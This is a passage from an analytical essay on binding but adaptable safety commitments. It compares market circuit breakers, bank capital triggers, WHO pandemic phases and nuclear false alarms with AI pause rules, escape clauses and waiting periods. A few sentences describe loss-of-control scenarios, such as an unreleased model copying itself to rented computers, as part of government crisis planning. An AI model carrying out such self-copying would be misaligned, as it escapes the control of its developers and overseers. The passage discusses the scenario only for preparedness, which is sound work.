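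| US, October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%) | None that late in the day | 550 points (7.2%) | Market closed early on one day |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | None | 7% | Market closed early on two of four days |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 20% | Four 15-minute halts and no early close |

The new limits first halted trading in March 2020, after COVID-19 reached the United States. The S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow, fell 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index fell further after every halt, to as much as 12.2 percent below the previous close on 16 March, but it never reached the second limit.

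The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that neither the 7 percent nor the 13 percent limit had acted as a magnet by prompting traders to sell before a halt. Its members came from the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, advised by large trading firms, so they were judging a system they ran or used. Their evidence is also weaker for the 7 percent limit than for the 13 percent limit. On three of the four days, the index fell 7 percent within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for such selling.

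Other studies partly agree. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of the magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that trading volume rose and investors bought shares that had fallen sharply. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told MIT Sloan that China's breaker was "clearly not a successful experiment," but also questioned whether the United States had needed to stop trading so often during a genuine economic shock.

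The best explanation for the difference is probably that waiting to sell was much riskier in China. Investors there who didn't sell after the first halt could be shut out for the rest of the day if the index fell another two percentage points. In the United States, the index would have had to fall another 13 percentage points before trading stopped for the day.

### Bank supervisors who had to act

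A bank's capital is roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American supervisors often let banks with almost no capital stay open, and the banks' losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls.

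The law sorts banks into five categories by their capital. A bank generally counts as undercapitalized if its capital is below 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, or if it fails either of two other tests. It must then submit a plan to restore its capital. Below 6 percent, it is significantly undercapitalized and faces harsher measures, which can include an order from supervisors to dismiss its managers. If its tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, drops to 2 percent of total assets, supervisors must generally close it within 90 days.

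This graded response was backed by a legal duty, but it still came too late in the financial crisis. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the government's deposit insurance fund money. By the end of the period, another 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered.

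The main problem was that capital is a late measure of a bank's trouble. Loans go bad, or managers take foolish risks, well before the losses show up in the bank's capital, and by then it may be impossible to save. Nearly half the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters. As a share of assets, their failures cost about as much as those of banks that had never gone through the process.

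The fixed trigger was late, but supervisors' discretion had not worked well either. Supervisors were free to step in before capital fell, and more than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. GAO found that in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days.

These figures probably make the system look worse than it was, because they leave out banks that raised capital in time to stay above the limits. Supervisors told GAO that the system helped by encouraging banks to do this and by making it easier to close failing banks in an orderly way. Nobody knows how many banks would have failed without it.

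### Would a better trigger have saved Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 without triggering prompt corrective action. Its parent company's main capital ratio was 12 percent at the end of 2022, above the average for similar banks. But most of its deposits were too large for the government to insure, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had also put much of their money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March, customers withdrew about $42 billion, and California closed the bank the next morning.

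GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that examiners had criticized the bank's handling of risk and its access to cash since 2018. In 2021 they reported "foundational shortcomings" in its plans for surviving a sudden loss of deposits. They began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed. Signature Bank in New York, which failed the same week, had ignored some criticisms for about five years, and its federal supervisor issued an enforcement action only the day before it closed. The two failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

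GAO argues that triggers based on something other than capital would have prompted earlier action. The argument is persuasive in the case of Silicon Valley Bank. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, while the typical bank of its size grew by a third, and it had three times as many open criticisms as the average bank in its supervisory group. A rule requiring enforcement when a serious criticism goes uncorrected for a year could well have forced supervisors to act before interest rates rose in 2022, but it's unclear whether the bank would have fixed its problems in time.

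A trigger based on the wrong warning sign would have missed this bank too. In 2020, examiners found that its stress tests showed plenty of cash for a prolonged crisis, but the tests did not cover periods of 30 days or less. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, warned GAO that the next crisis might have different warning signs from past ones. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, defended its flexible procedures by arguing that specific criteria could limit examiners' judgment about new risks, but its examiners were slow to use that judgment, which weakens the argument.

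In August 2023 the FDIC began requiring its examiners to consider enforcement if a serious criticism of a bank is still open after one round of examinations. Officials said they planned to make enforcement mandatory in such cases. Other reforms have been very slow. GAO and others have said since the 1990s that capital is a late signal of a bank's problems. A 2010 law required the Federal Reserve to set earlier triggers for large banks, but the rule it proposed in 2012 never became final. According to GAO, Congress had still not acted on the matter by February 2026, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures.

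### The pandemic phases of 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) used a scale of six phases to tell governments how close the world was to an influenza pandemic. The top phase depended only on how widely a new virus was spreading from person to person in different regions, not on how many people it killed.

In April 2009, laboratories confirmed cases of a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, in Mexico and the United States. Hine's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010), an independent review of the British response, shows that WHO moved to Phase 4 on 27 April and to Phase 5 almost immediately afterward. By 26 May, 46 countries had reported 12,954 cases and 92 deaths, according to KFF's *U.S. Releases $1B For H1N1 Vaccine Testing, Production*, and WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, was defending her decision not to declare Phase 6. WHO declared Phase 6 on 11 June, according to the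 Congressional Research Service's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2009).

The declaration had consequences that WHO did not control. Some governments had signed advance vaccine agreements that would take effect at Phase 6, and countries without them had to wait. *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* describes a few manufacturers racing to produce a vaccine, partly because such agreements obliged them to switch production.

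Britain's purchase shows how hard these contracts could be to adjust. Williams reports that the government ordered 132 million doses from Baxter and GlaxoSmithKline, enough to give each person two. The virus turned out to be mild for most people, and one dose was often enough. Britain could cancel part of the Baxter order, but according to CIDRAP's *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning*, GlaxoSmithKline had not agreed to a break clause. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reports that about 4.9 million people in priority groups in England received the vaccine and just over 20 million doses were left over. The £1.2 billion in the headline was the cost of the whole British response.

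Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and even of declaring Phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of an investigation by a committee of outside experts, found no evidence of commercial influence and pointed out that WHO had delayed the declaration rather than rushed it. But WHO had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, and five of them had declared possible conflicts of interest. Secrecy about advisers is bound to cause suspicion when a declaration is worth a great deal of money to somebody.

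The committee also defended the early alarm. Of 899 patients in a study of Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths, but countries had to order vaccine before anyone could know this.

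The committee criticized the plan's design more strongly. Officials had spent years preparing for bird flu, which killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Swine flu, caused by the H1N1 virus, spread easily but killed far fewer of those infected. The plan assumed that health workers might contain an outbreak at its source, yet H1N1 reached several countries within days. The committee called the phases "needlessly complex" because there were more phases than distinct responses. It suggested using three phases and assessing severity separately, while still defining a pandemic by its spread.

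British reviewers also recommended more flexible triggers, based on evidence about the virus instead of WHO's alert level, and contracts that let the government change the quantity ordered. The country's plans had no triggers for ending a response.

WHO replaced the six phases in 2013 with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. These describe the global situation, and each government is now supposed to act on its own risk assessment instead of on the phase. Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a formal "pandemic emergency." Besides wide spread, the requirements include a danger that the disease will overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption.

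### False alarms of nuclear attack

A mistaken response would do the most harm in nuclear early warning. During the Cold War, a missile from the other side could arrive in half an hour or less, so both superpowers planned for the possibility of launching their own missiles before the enemy's landed. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers received warnings of an attack but did not treat them as decisive.

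On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) and other American command centers showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training exercise that had somehow entered the live system. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. NORAD later moved such tests to a separate facility.

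On 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the US bomber force showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more, then none, and then missiles launched from land. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own sensors showed no missiles, and the numbers on the screens made little sense. The same fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD's communications system constantly sent test messages that looked like attack reports with zero missiles, and the faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD redesigned the messages and added error checks.

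American procedures helped here because a warning first led to a series of conference calls in which officers judged whether it was real. A Senate inquiry by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart counted 147 warnings in 18 months that were serious enough to evaluate as possible attacks. Four more led to a higher alert for bombers or missile crews. The early steps were quick and close to automatic, but a launch required the president's order.

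In the best-known Soviet case, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at an early-warning center near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and did not expect the United States to start a war with five missiles. Ground radar never confirmed an attack. The satellite had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines, and Soviet engineers later changed the system.

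It is disputed how close the false alarm came to starting a war, though Petrov is often called the man who saved the world. His job was to assess and report the warning, and he had no power to launch anything. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several systems. Skeptics think the General Staff would have waited for radar confirmation whatever he reported. Others reply that Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack that autumn, and that a confident report from Petrov would have left them only minutes to disagree. Much of the evidence comes from Petrov's own account, which became public years later. He said he was only about half sure at the time that the alarm was false.

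The three alarms show that a machine should not have launched missiles on those signals, but not that people are good at telling real warnings from false ones. None of the warnings was real, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right each time. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft, and an officer told the operators not to worry because he thought they were American bombers. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor.

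### When automatic responses helped and when they harmed

Faulty signals caused trouble in two ways. In the nuclear cases the reading was false, and a second, independent sensor exposed the error. In banking and public health the reading was usually correct but measured the wrong thing. More accurate capital figures would not have revealed Silicon Valley Bank's dependence on nervous depositors, and more accurate maps of swine flu would not have shown how mild it was. An AI developer can catch a faulty score by repeating the test, but that won't help if the test measures knowledge of biology when the danger depends on laboratory skill.

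Automatic responses did the least harm when the first step was small and reversible. A 15-minute trading halt cost American investors little, and bomber crews could switch off their engines. Even these steps carry some risk if others are watching. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter after the 1979 alarm expressing concern. Gradual steps also don't make up for starting late, as the failed banks show.

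The effect of anticipating a trigger depended on what people could do about it. A bank that sees itself approaching a capital limit can raise money to stay above it, which is the law's purpose, but a single investor can't keep an index from falling and can only try to sell before everyone else does. A single AI policy could have both effects. A developer that expects to reach a threshold may prepare its safeguards early, as Anthropic did before its third safety level, but engineers who expect a long halt might rush to finish a training run first.

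How quickly anyone repaired a rule depended on who had the authority and whether they wanted to use it. Chinese regulators suspended their rule within a day of its second failure. In American banking, only Congress could amend the 1991 law, but after GAO's 2011 review the supervisors decided not to recommend that Congress add earlier triggers. The Federal Reserve also never finished the rule that the 2010 law required. WHO could revise its phases but not the contracts that governments had tied to them. A company would be in a similar position if a legislature attached its own penalties or shutdown orders to the company's safety threshold. Lowering the threshold to get an earlier warning would then also trigger the penalties earlier.

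## How can a plan be binding and still adaptable?

A plan can be binding and still adaptable if it settles in advance who must act, by when, and what happens if they do nothing, but lets them choose the action once they know the facts. However, any flexibility also makes it easier for a reluctant company to evade its commitments.

### Steps, deadlines and defaults

In the earlier example of a company whose unfinished model begins to pass weapons tests just after a break-in, the policy could replace a single order to stop with a series of steps. On the first day, the company cuts most staff off from the model and repeats the tests with new questions. If the model passes again, the company stops the training run and moves the saved copy to isolated storage. It deletes the copy only if it cannot keep the copy secure. A false alarm then means a few days of restricted access, and the company can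 undo every step except the deletion.

A company that would rather carry on can stay on the lowest step for months by always waiting for one more test. A time limit makes this harder. For example, the policy could require the company to move up a step after two weeks unless it had shown that the first result was wrong. The steps also need to be far enough apart. China's circuit breaker failed partly because its second limit was so close to the first, which gave traders a reason to hurry. Engineers would have a similar reason if they thought that one warning made a long halt almost certain.

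Alternatively, the trigger can require a decision instead of a specific action. A named executive then has, say, 72 hours to choose between pausing, restricting the model and continuing, and must sign a record of the choice. This helps the company avoid acting on a flawed test result, because the executive can weigh the result against what else the staff know about the model. It also prevents a warning from going unread. But continuing is always an option, so an executive under pressure from customers could choose it every time, and the company would document each warning without acting on it.

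A plan can set a default that executives can override only if they publish their reasons. For example, training might stop after 72 hours unless they override the default. If the executives disagree, or are too busy with the break-in to meet, the company pauses training. To continue, someone has to sign an explanation that employees, journalists and regulators can compare with later events. The best default is the one that does less lasting damage if it turns out to be wrong. For a training run, that usually means stopping, because the developer can resume it later. If hospitals already use a model to defend their networks, the safer default may be to keep it running.

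Publishing reasons can become a formality. A company might write only "We judged the risk acceptable", and it can often say truthfully that the details would help attackers. A policy can limit this by listing what the explanation must contain, such as the test results, the strongest evidence against the decision, and the findings that would lead the company to reverse it. The company could give an outside reviewer the full text immediately and publish the sensitive parts later.

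### Ending a pause and changing the rules

An exit condition protects the company from an endless pause and lets its staff and investors plan. Here, training might resume once investigators have determined whether the intruder copied the weights, and once an outside team has spent two weeks trying and failing to get weapons advice from the model. Outsiders could check both conditions. OpenAI's condition in September 2026, "additional safeguards," was too vague for outsiders to check.

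A company is tempted to set an easy condition for ending a pause, but one that is too demanding may keep the pause going forever. A review date deals with this better than an expiry date. The company can wait out a pause that lapses after 90 days, but it has a reason to use the time if the board must decide on day 90 whether to renew, replace or end the pause, and must explain its choice.

The company also needs a way to correct mistaken rules without being free to drop rules just because they are hard to meet. A notice period would partly achieve this. Stricter rules could take effect immediately, and weaker ones 60 days after publication. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it had to comply. Under a 60-day rule, it would have had to publish the change by late March, meet the old standard, or delay the model.

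A 60-day notice period also keeps a harmful rule in force for 60 days, which is far too long if the rule blocks an urgent repair. A company can also get around a notice period by weakening its policy early, when few people are watching, or by amending it so often that readers lose track. A full record of changes makes the second tactic less effective. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), since superseded, has a changelog that goes back to the first version.

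### Outside reviewers and rehearsals

Many of these rules depend on facts that the company would prefer to judge for itself, such as whether a test was faulty or whether it has met an exit condition. An outside reviewer can judge them instead. Amodei's 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes "embedded evaluators" from organizations such as METR, who would have continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training processes and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with such evaluators.

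Permanent access matters in a crisis because a reviewer who already knows the company's systems could give an opinion within days. But evaluators who can only observe and report might not change what the company does. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but their record is mixed. Examiners had criticized Silicon Valley Bank for years before it failed. Reviewers who rely on a company for access may also soften their conclusions.

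Giving reviewers a veto over everything would remove this weakness but would also let an unreasonable reviewer do serious harm, as Karnofsky feared. A narrower power is probably better. The reviewer could have five days to rule on one factual question, such as whether the exit condition has been met. The company would still decide what to do about the model, but it could no longer dispute the finding.

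Rehearsal finds faults that nobody would notice by reading the policy. The company could act out the break-in during a quiet month. It might learn that moving the weights to isolated storage takes nine days, or that only one employee knows how to do it. Russian ministers in July 1914 could have learned from a similar exercise that a partial mobilization would obstruct a full one. Such an exercise can be as simple as a few officials talking through a scenario.

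Companies can make drills easy or promise more than they can do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls it "performative compliance" when an organization files a detailed plan that it has neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out. Outsiders could reduce the problem by choosing the scenario and its date without telling the company. They would have to label the exercise data clearly, since NORAD's 1979 false alarm began with a training exercise.

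### METR's escape clause and what it costs to use

Even a well-designed plan may be disastrous to follow in some cases. It is hard to write an escape clause that covers those cases without also letting the company out whenever the commitment goes against its interests.

METR's 2023 clause lets a cautious developer with careless rivals go ahead, but only "in some scenarios" and as a last resort. Most of the text concerns what the developer must do in return. It must admit to its employees, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe, and say that AI systems, including its own, pose a catastrophic risk now. It must also keep working with governments on immediate limits that would apply to every developer, including itself, and keep testing for dangerous capabilities. It remains accountable for going ahead.

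A developer that uses the clause has to announce that it is going ahead with dangerous AI. METR expected developers to work harder on their protections to avoid ever having to make that announcement. Karnofsky's later, shorter version had no comparable requirement.

Under METR's wording, a developer can still invoke the exception without any outsider agreeing that its rivals are dangerous enough, and it does not have to tell the general public. The exception also has no expiry date, so a developer that invoked it during one close race could keep relying on it after the race had ended.

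The economist Susanne Lohmann worked out the theory of such clauses in 1992, using central banks as her example. A government that knows it will be tempted to cause inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This works well in ordinary times, but after a severe economic shock such a banker will be too strict. Lohmann's solution is to let the government overrule the banker, but with a penalty for doing so. The penalty should be large enough to stop the government from overruling the banker whenever it is tempted, but small enough that it will still do so in a disaster, when the banker's strictness would do great damage.

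In Lohmann's model, the government never overrides the banker, because the banker can see when a shock is bad enough to make an override worthwhile and gives way just far enough to prevent one. Something similar could happen in an AI company where a safety officer sets the length of a pause and the chief executive can overrule the officer only by a public announcement. The chief executive would accept most of the officer's decisions, and in an extreme case the officer would adjust the pause before being overruled. The override clause may therefore influence decisions even if nobody ever uses it. But this depends on the officer knowing as much about the emergency as the chief executive does.

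### How large should the cost be?

The earlier example of a company choosing the length of a pause shows what the right cost depends on. In 95 percent of cases, the right pause is again 8 or 16 weeks, with equal odds. In the other 5 percent, there is an emergency and the right pause is 34 weeks. The company knows which case it is in, and it always wants a pause 6 weeks shorter than the right one. The loss is still the square of the error in weeks.

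A company that uses the escape clause chooses its favorite pause and pays the cost, which also counts as a loss.

| Right pause | Chance | Loss under a fixed 12-week rule | Loss under discretion | Loss if the clause costs 50 | Loss if the clause costs 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 47.5% | 16 | 36 | 86 | 16 |
| 16 weeks | 47.5% | 16 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| 34 weeks | 5% | 484 | 36 | 86 | 186 |
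| Average | | 39.4 | 36 | 52.75 | 24.5 |

Although emergencies are rare, they make the fixed rule worse than discretion. Even the best fixed pause, 13.1 weeks, would only lower the rule's loss to 38.2. An escape clause with a penalty of 150 for using it does much better than a fixed rule or discretion, but one with a penalty of 50 does worse than discretion.

The rule requires a 12-week pause, and the company measures its loss as the square of the difference, in weeks, between that and the pause it wants. If the right pause is 8 weeks, the company wants 2, so following the rule gives it a loss of 100. If the right pause is 16 weeks, it wants 10, and the loss is only 4. In the emergency it wants 28, and the loss is 256. The company uses the escape clause whenever that would bring a smaller loss than following the rule. If using the clause brings a loss of 50, the company uses it in the emergency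 but also in every 8-week case. Raising that loss to 150 limits its use to the emergency.

The cost must therefore lie between 100 and 256. Within that range a lower cost is better, because the company still has to pay it in a real emergency. The average loss rises from about 22 at the bottom of the range to almost 30 at the top. If the cost were a fine paid to the public, it would not be a loss to society, and the average loss would be 17.

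But this emergency doesn't need an escape clause, because the company wants a longer pause than the rule requires. A rule that sets a minimum of 12 weeks would allow that without a penalty, and would also reduce the average loss to 17. No penalty is needed because a company has little reason to fake an emergency that keeps its own model off the market for longer.

Suppose that in the 5 percent of cases the emergency calls for no pause at all, perhaps because defenders urgently need a better model to stop an attack. The company also wants no pause, so the 12-week rule costs it 144 (12²). In an ordinary 8-week case, the rule still costs it 100. The workable range for the clause's cost therefore shrinks to between 100 and 144, and even within that range the clause achieves very little. Setting the cost at 120 cuts the average loss from 22.4, under the fixed rule, to 21.2.

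Overestimating the reputational damage from using the clause is also much more dangerous than underestimating it. If the damage turned out to be 150, the company would never use the clause, and the loss would return to 22.4. If it turned out to be 90, the company would also use the clause in every 8-week case, and the average loss would jump to about 72. Nobody can predict the reputational damage from a public confession to within a quarter of its value, so a company that relies on embarrassment should make its clause more embarrassing than seems necessary.

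Escape clauses are hardest to police when the emergency calls for what the company already wanted to do, because honest and dishonest uses then look alike. Competitor clauses have this problem. A careless rival close behind may be a good reason to carry on, but a company that simply wanted to win would give the same reason. In such cases, requiring proof of the emergency works better than charging the company for using the clause. If a reviewer could confirm the emergency, the company could skip the pause without paying, and the average loss would fall to 15.2.

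### Preparing for many futures instead of one

All these designs assume that somebody has chosen a sensible trigger. Mengesha argues that plans based on a single forecast tend to fail because the parties either never agree on the forecast and do nothing, or agree on one that turns out to be wrong. Planners who work on floods and nuclear power have an alternative called robust decision making. They test a plan against hundreds of plausible futures, look for those in which it fails, and revise it until it does tolerably well in most.

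A planner could test the 12-week pause this way. The pause would work well if the model was dangerous and its weights were safe, but badly if the intruder had already copied them, because stopping the company's own training does nothing about a stolen model. The company might then decide to add a way to warn the government and the cloud providers a thief could use to run the model, and it could make that decision without knowing how likely the theft was.

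Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they weren't sure where the threshold for catastrophe was, they stopped contributing enough, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Each expected the others to hold back. AI developers also disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are, and they don't know what other developers would do on reaching one.

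To reduce this uncertainty, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose a set of crisis scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for them. Each plan would state the trigger, the action, and the money and staff set aside for it. The authority would look for gaps and for plans that clash. If the European armies of 1914 had filed their plans in such a registry, it would have shown that a step one country took as a precaution would trigger another country's plan, although no general staff would have agreed to take part. Mengesha accepts that rivalry rules out a global version for now, and suggests starting within one country or between allies.

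Companies might also post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This is Schelling's $5,000 bet in another form, and it would put a known price on using an escape clause. But a company could protect its money by choosing a trigger that would rarely be met. The registry would have to grade the triggers too, as Mengesha suggests by linking the quality of a plan to benefits such as government contracts.

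### Deciding what a government must be able to do

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* takes this further by leaving triggers out. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what capabilities a government would need in a wide range of AI crises. A capability here is something the government can do, such as shutting down a deployed model, not something the model can do. For example, officials can plan for an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers without knowing how likely this is or when it might happen. They can work out who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers they would need to stop it.

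The method builds on defense and disaster planning, and has three stages:

1. Planners collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. Within each type of crisis they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations.
2. They rate each capability in each scenario. They ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
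3. They apply a decision rule. A cautious government might rank capabilities by how often they help without serious side effects, while another might count only those that help in the worst disasters.

A wide range of scenarios guards against preparing only for a repeat of the last crisis. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American planning exercise were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

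In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities across scenarios involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. They judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Coordination ranked near the top under most decision rules, which suggests that a government could begin by naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and allies, neither of which would cost much.

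The researchers made the ratings themselves, at most two for each capability, and say the results are tentative. Because most decision rules gave similar rankings, they hope a government could start preparing before settling how much risk to accept. One exception weakens this argument. When they counted only measures that could change the outcome of a crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 percent. A government with money for only one would still have to decide what it cared about.

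Capabilities keep options open, which addresses the worst fault of the planning in 1914. The German staff lost an option when it stopped maintaining its plan for an eastern deployment. But the method doesn't include rules for when to use a capability, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't stop a government from hesitating. A government would still need triggers and deadlines, but they could be less specific because it would be ready to respond in several ways.

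### Safety cases

A safety case also lets the developer choose which evidence and safeguards to rely on, so it can replace an outdated test without amending the policy. If uncertainty leaves a model in the grey zone, the developer can't proceed. Under a policy based on capability thresholds, the same uncertainty may mean that no response is triggered.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a strict version in which a company must halt development if outside auditors are not convinced by its argument that a model is safe. Westover thinks this would often fail to stop dangerous models, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a highly capable model. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, under great pressure to let the work continue. They might favor some companies over others, and the company being audited would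 get outside approval for carrying on as before.

He also argues that a system that only blocks dangerous releases acts too late. A thief might steal a company's methods even if the company never released the model it built with them. Rivals would find a promise to stop later hard to believe, and if the stop came suddenly, governments might have no time to negotiate. Companies would also have a reason to keep their models out of public use and away from difficult tests, which would leave the public less aware of what AI could do.

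The objection about late action applies only to narrow safety cases. Anthropic's recommended standard covers stolen copies of a model, and OpenAI is developing safety cases for training. The objection about judgment is much stronger, and it applies even more to broader safety cases because auditors have more to assess. For now, a safety case probably works best alongside a simple rule that doesn't depend on the auditors, such as a minimum delay before a new model is used for certain work.

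### Proposals to slow down together

Such rules became a serious proposal in 2026, when the leaders of several AI companies said the industry should slow down. If every company has to respond to the same trigger, none falls behind the others by complying, and competitor clauses become less necessary.

In June, Anthropic called for agreed conditions for starting a pause and for lifting one. The conditions for lifting it matter because companies are more likely to join a pause if they know how it ends. In September, Amodei proposed in an essay that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments also try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He noted that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports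 that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

These statements showed that the companies were willing to talk about slowing down, but did not specify a shared trigger for doing so. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that nobody knew what "pacing" meant, and warned that policymakers who needed a mechanism quickly would choose a flawed one. Karpf questioned whether the industry should set its own pace, and pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race. A rule that delays every company by the same number of weeks would keep Anthropic ahead.

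### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei proposed more specifically that a company that has trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as suggesting a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially," which a government agency could extend substantially. The aim is to prevent AI models from building successors, generation after generation, without human understanding.

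This if-then rule is well designed in several respects. The trigger doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is dangerous. The wait has a known end and the agency can extend it, like the 12-week minimum in the example above. The response is also narrow, since the company could still sell the model, use it to fix security flaws, or study its alignment during the wait. Most emergencies therefore wouldn't require an exemption.

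The rule would also create new arguments. A company could improve its models in many small steps and say that none was "significantly" better than the last. It could describe a project as safety research even though the results would also make its next model more capable. And because the rule doesn't require a company to use the wait well, the wait could end on its fixed date without anybody having learned anything about the model.

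A waiting period may not delay AI progress much, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
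|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of figures come from the same project's work, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. He also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Even so, the delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

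Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extreme capabilities, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland is more favorable, calling the experiment "non-negligible" and good practice for longer waits. A short wait can also reveal problems with the rule, such as disputes over what counts as capability research, while they are still easy to fix.

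Anthropic took two other steps that were less like rules. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by then. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. Both decisions are cautious, but neither has a public test for when it should end.

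Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. They are measuring different things, because research continues during the delay. The next breakthrough comes at almost the same time, but Anthropic gets six more weeks to prepare protections for the model before it exists.

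### Stricter and more adjustable limits

Westover would prefer a six-month wait, or a ban on AI research that uses any model made after January 2026. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit that a regulator could adjust by degrees. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then have to move some of that computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In one illustration, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 percent to 19 percent.

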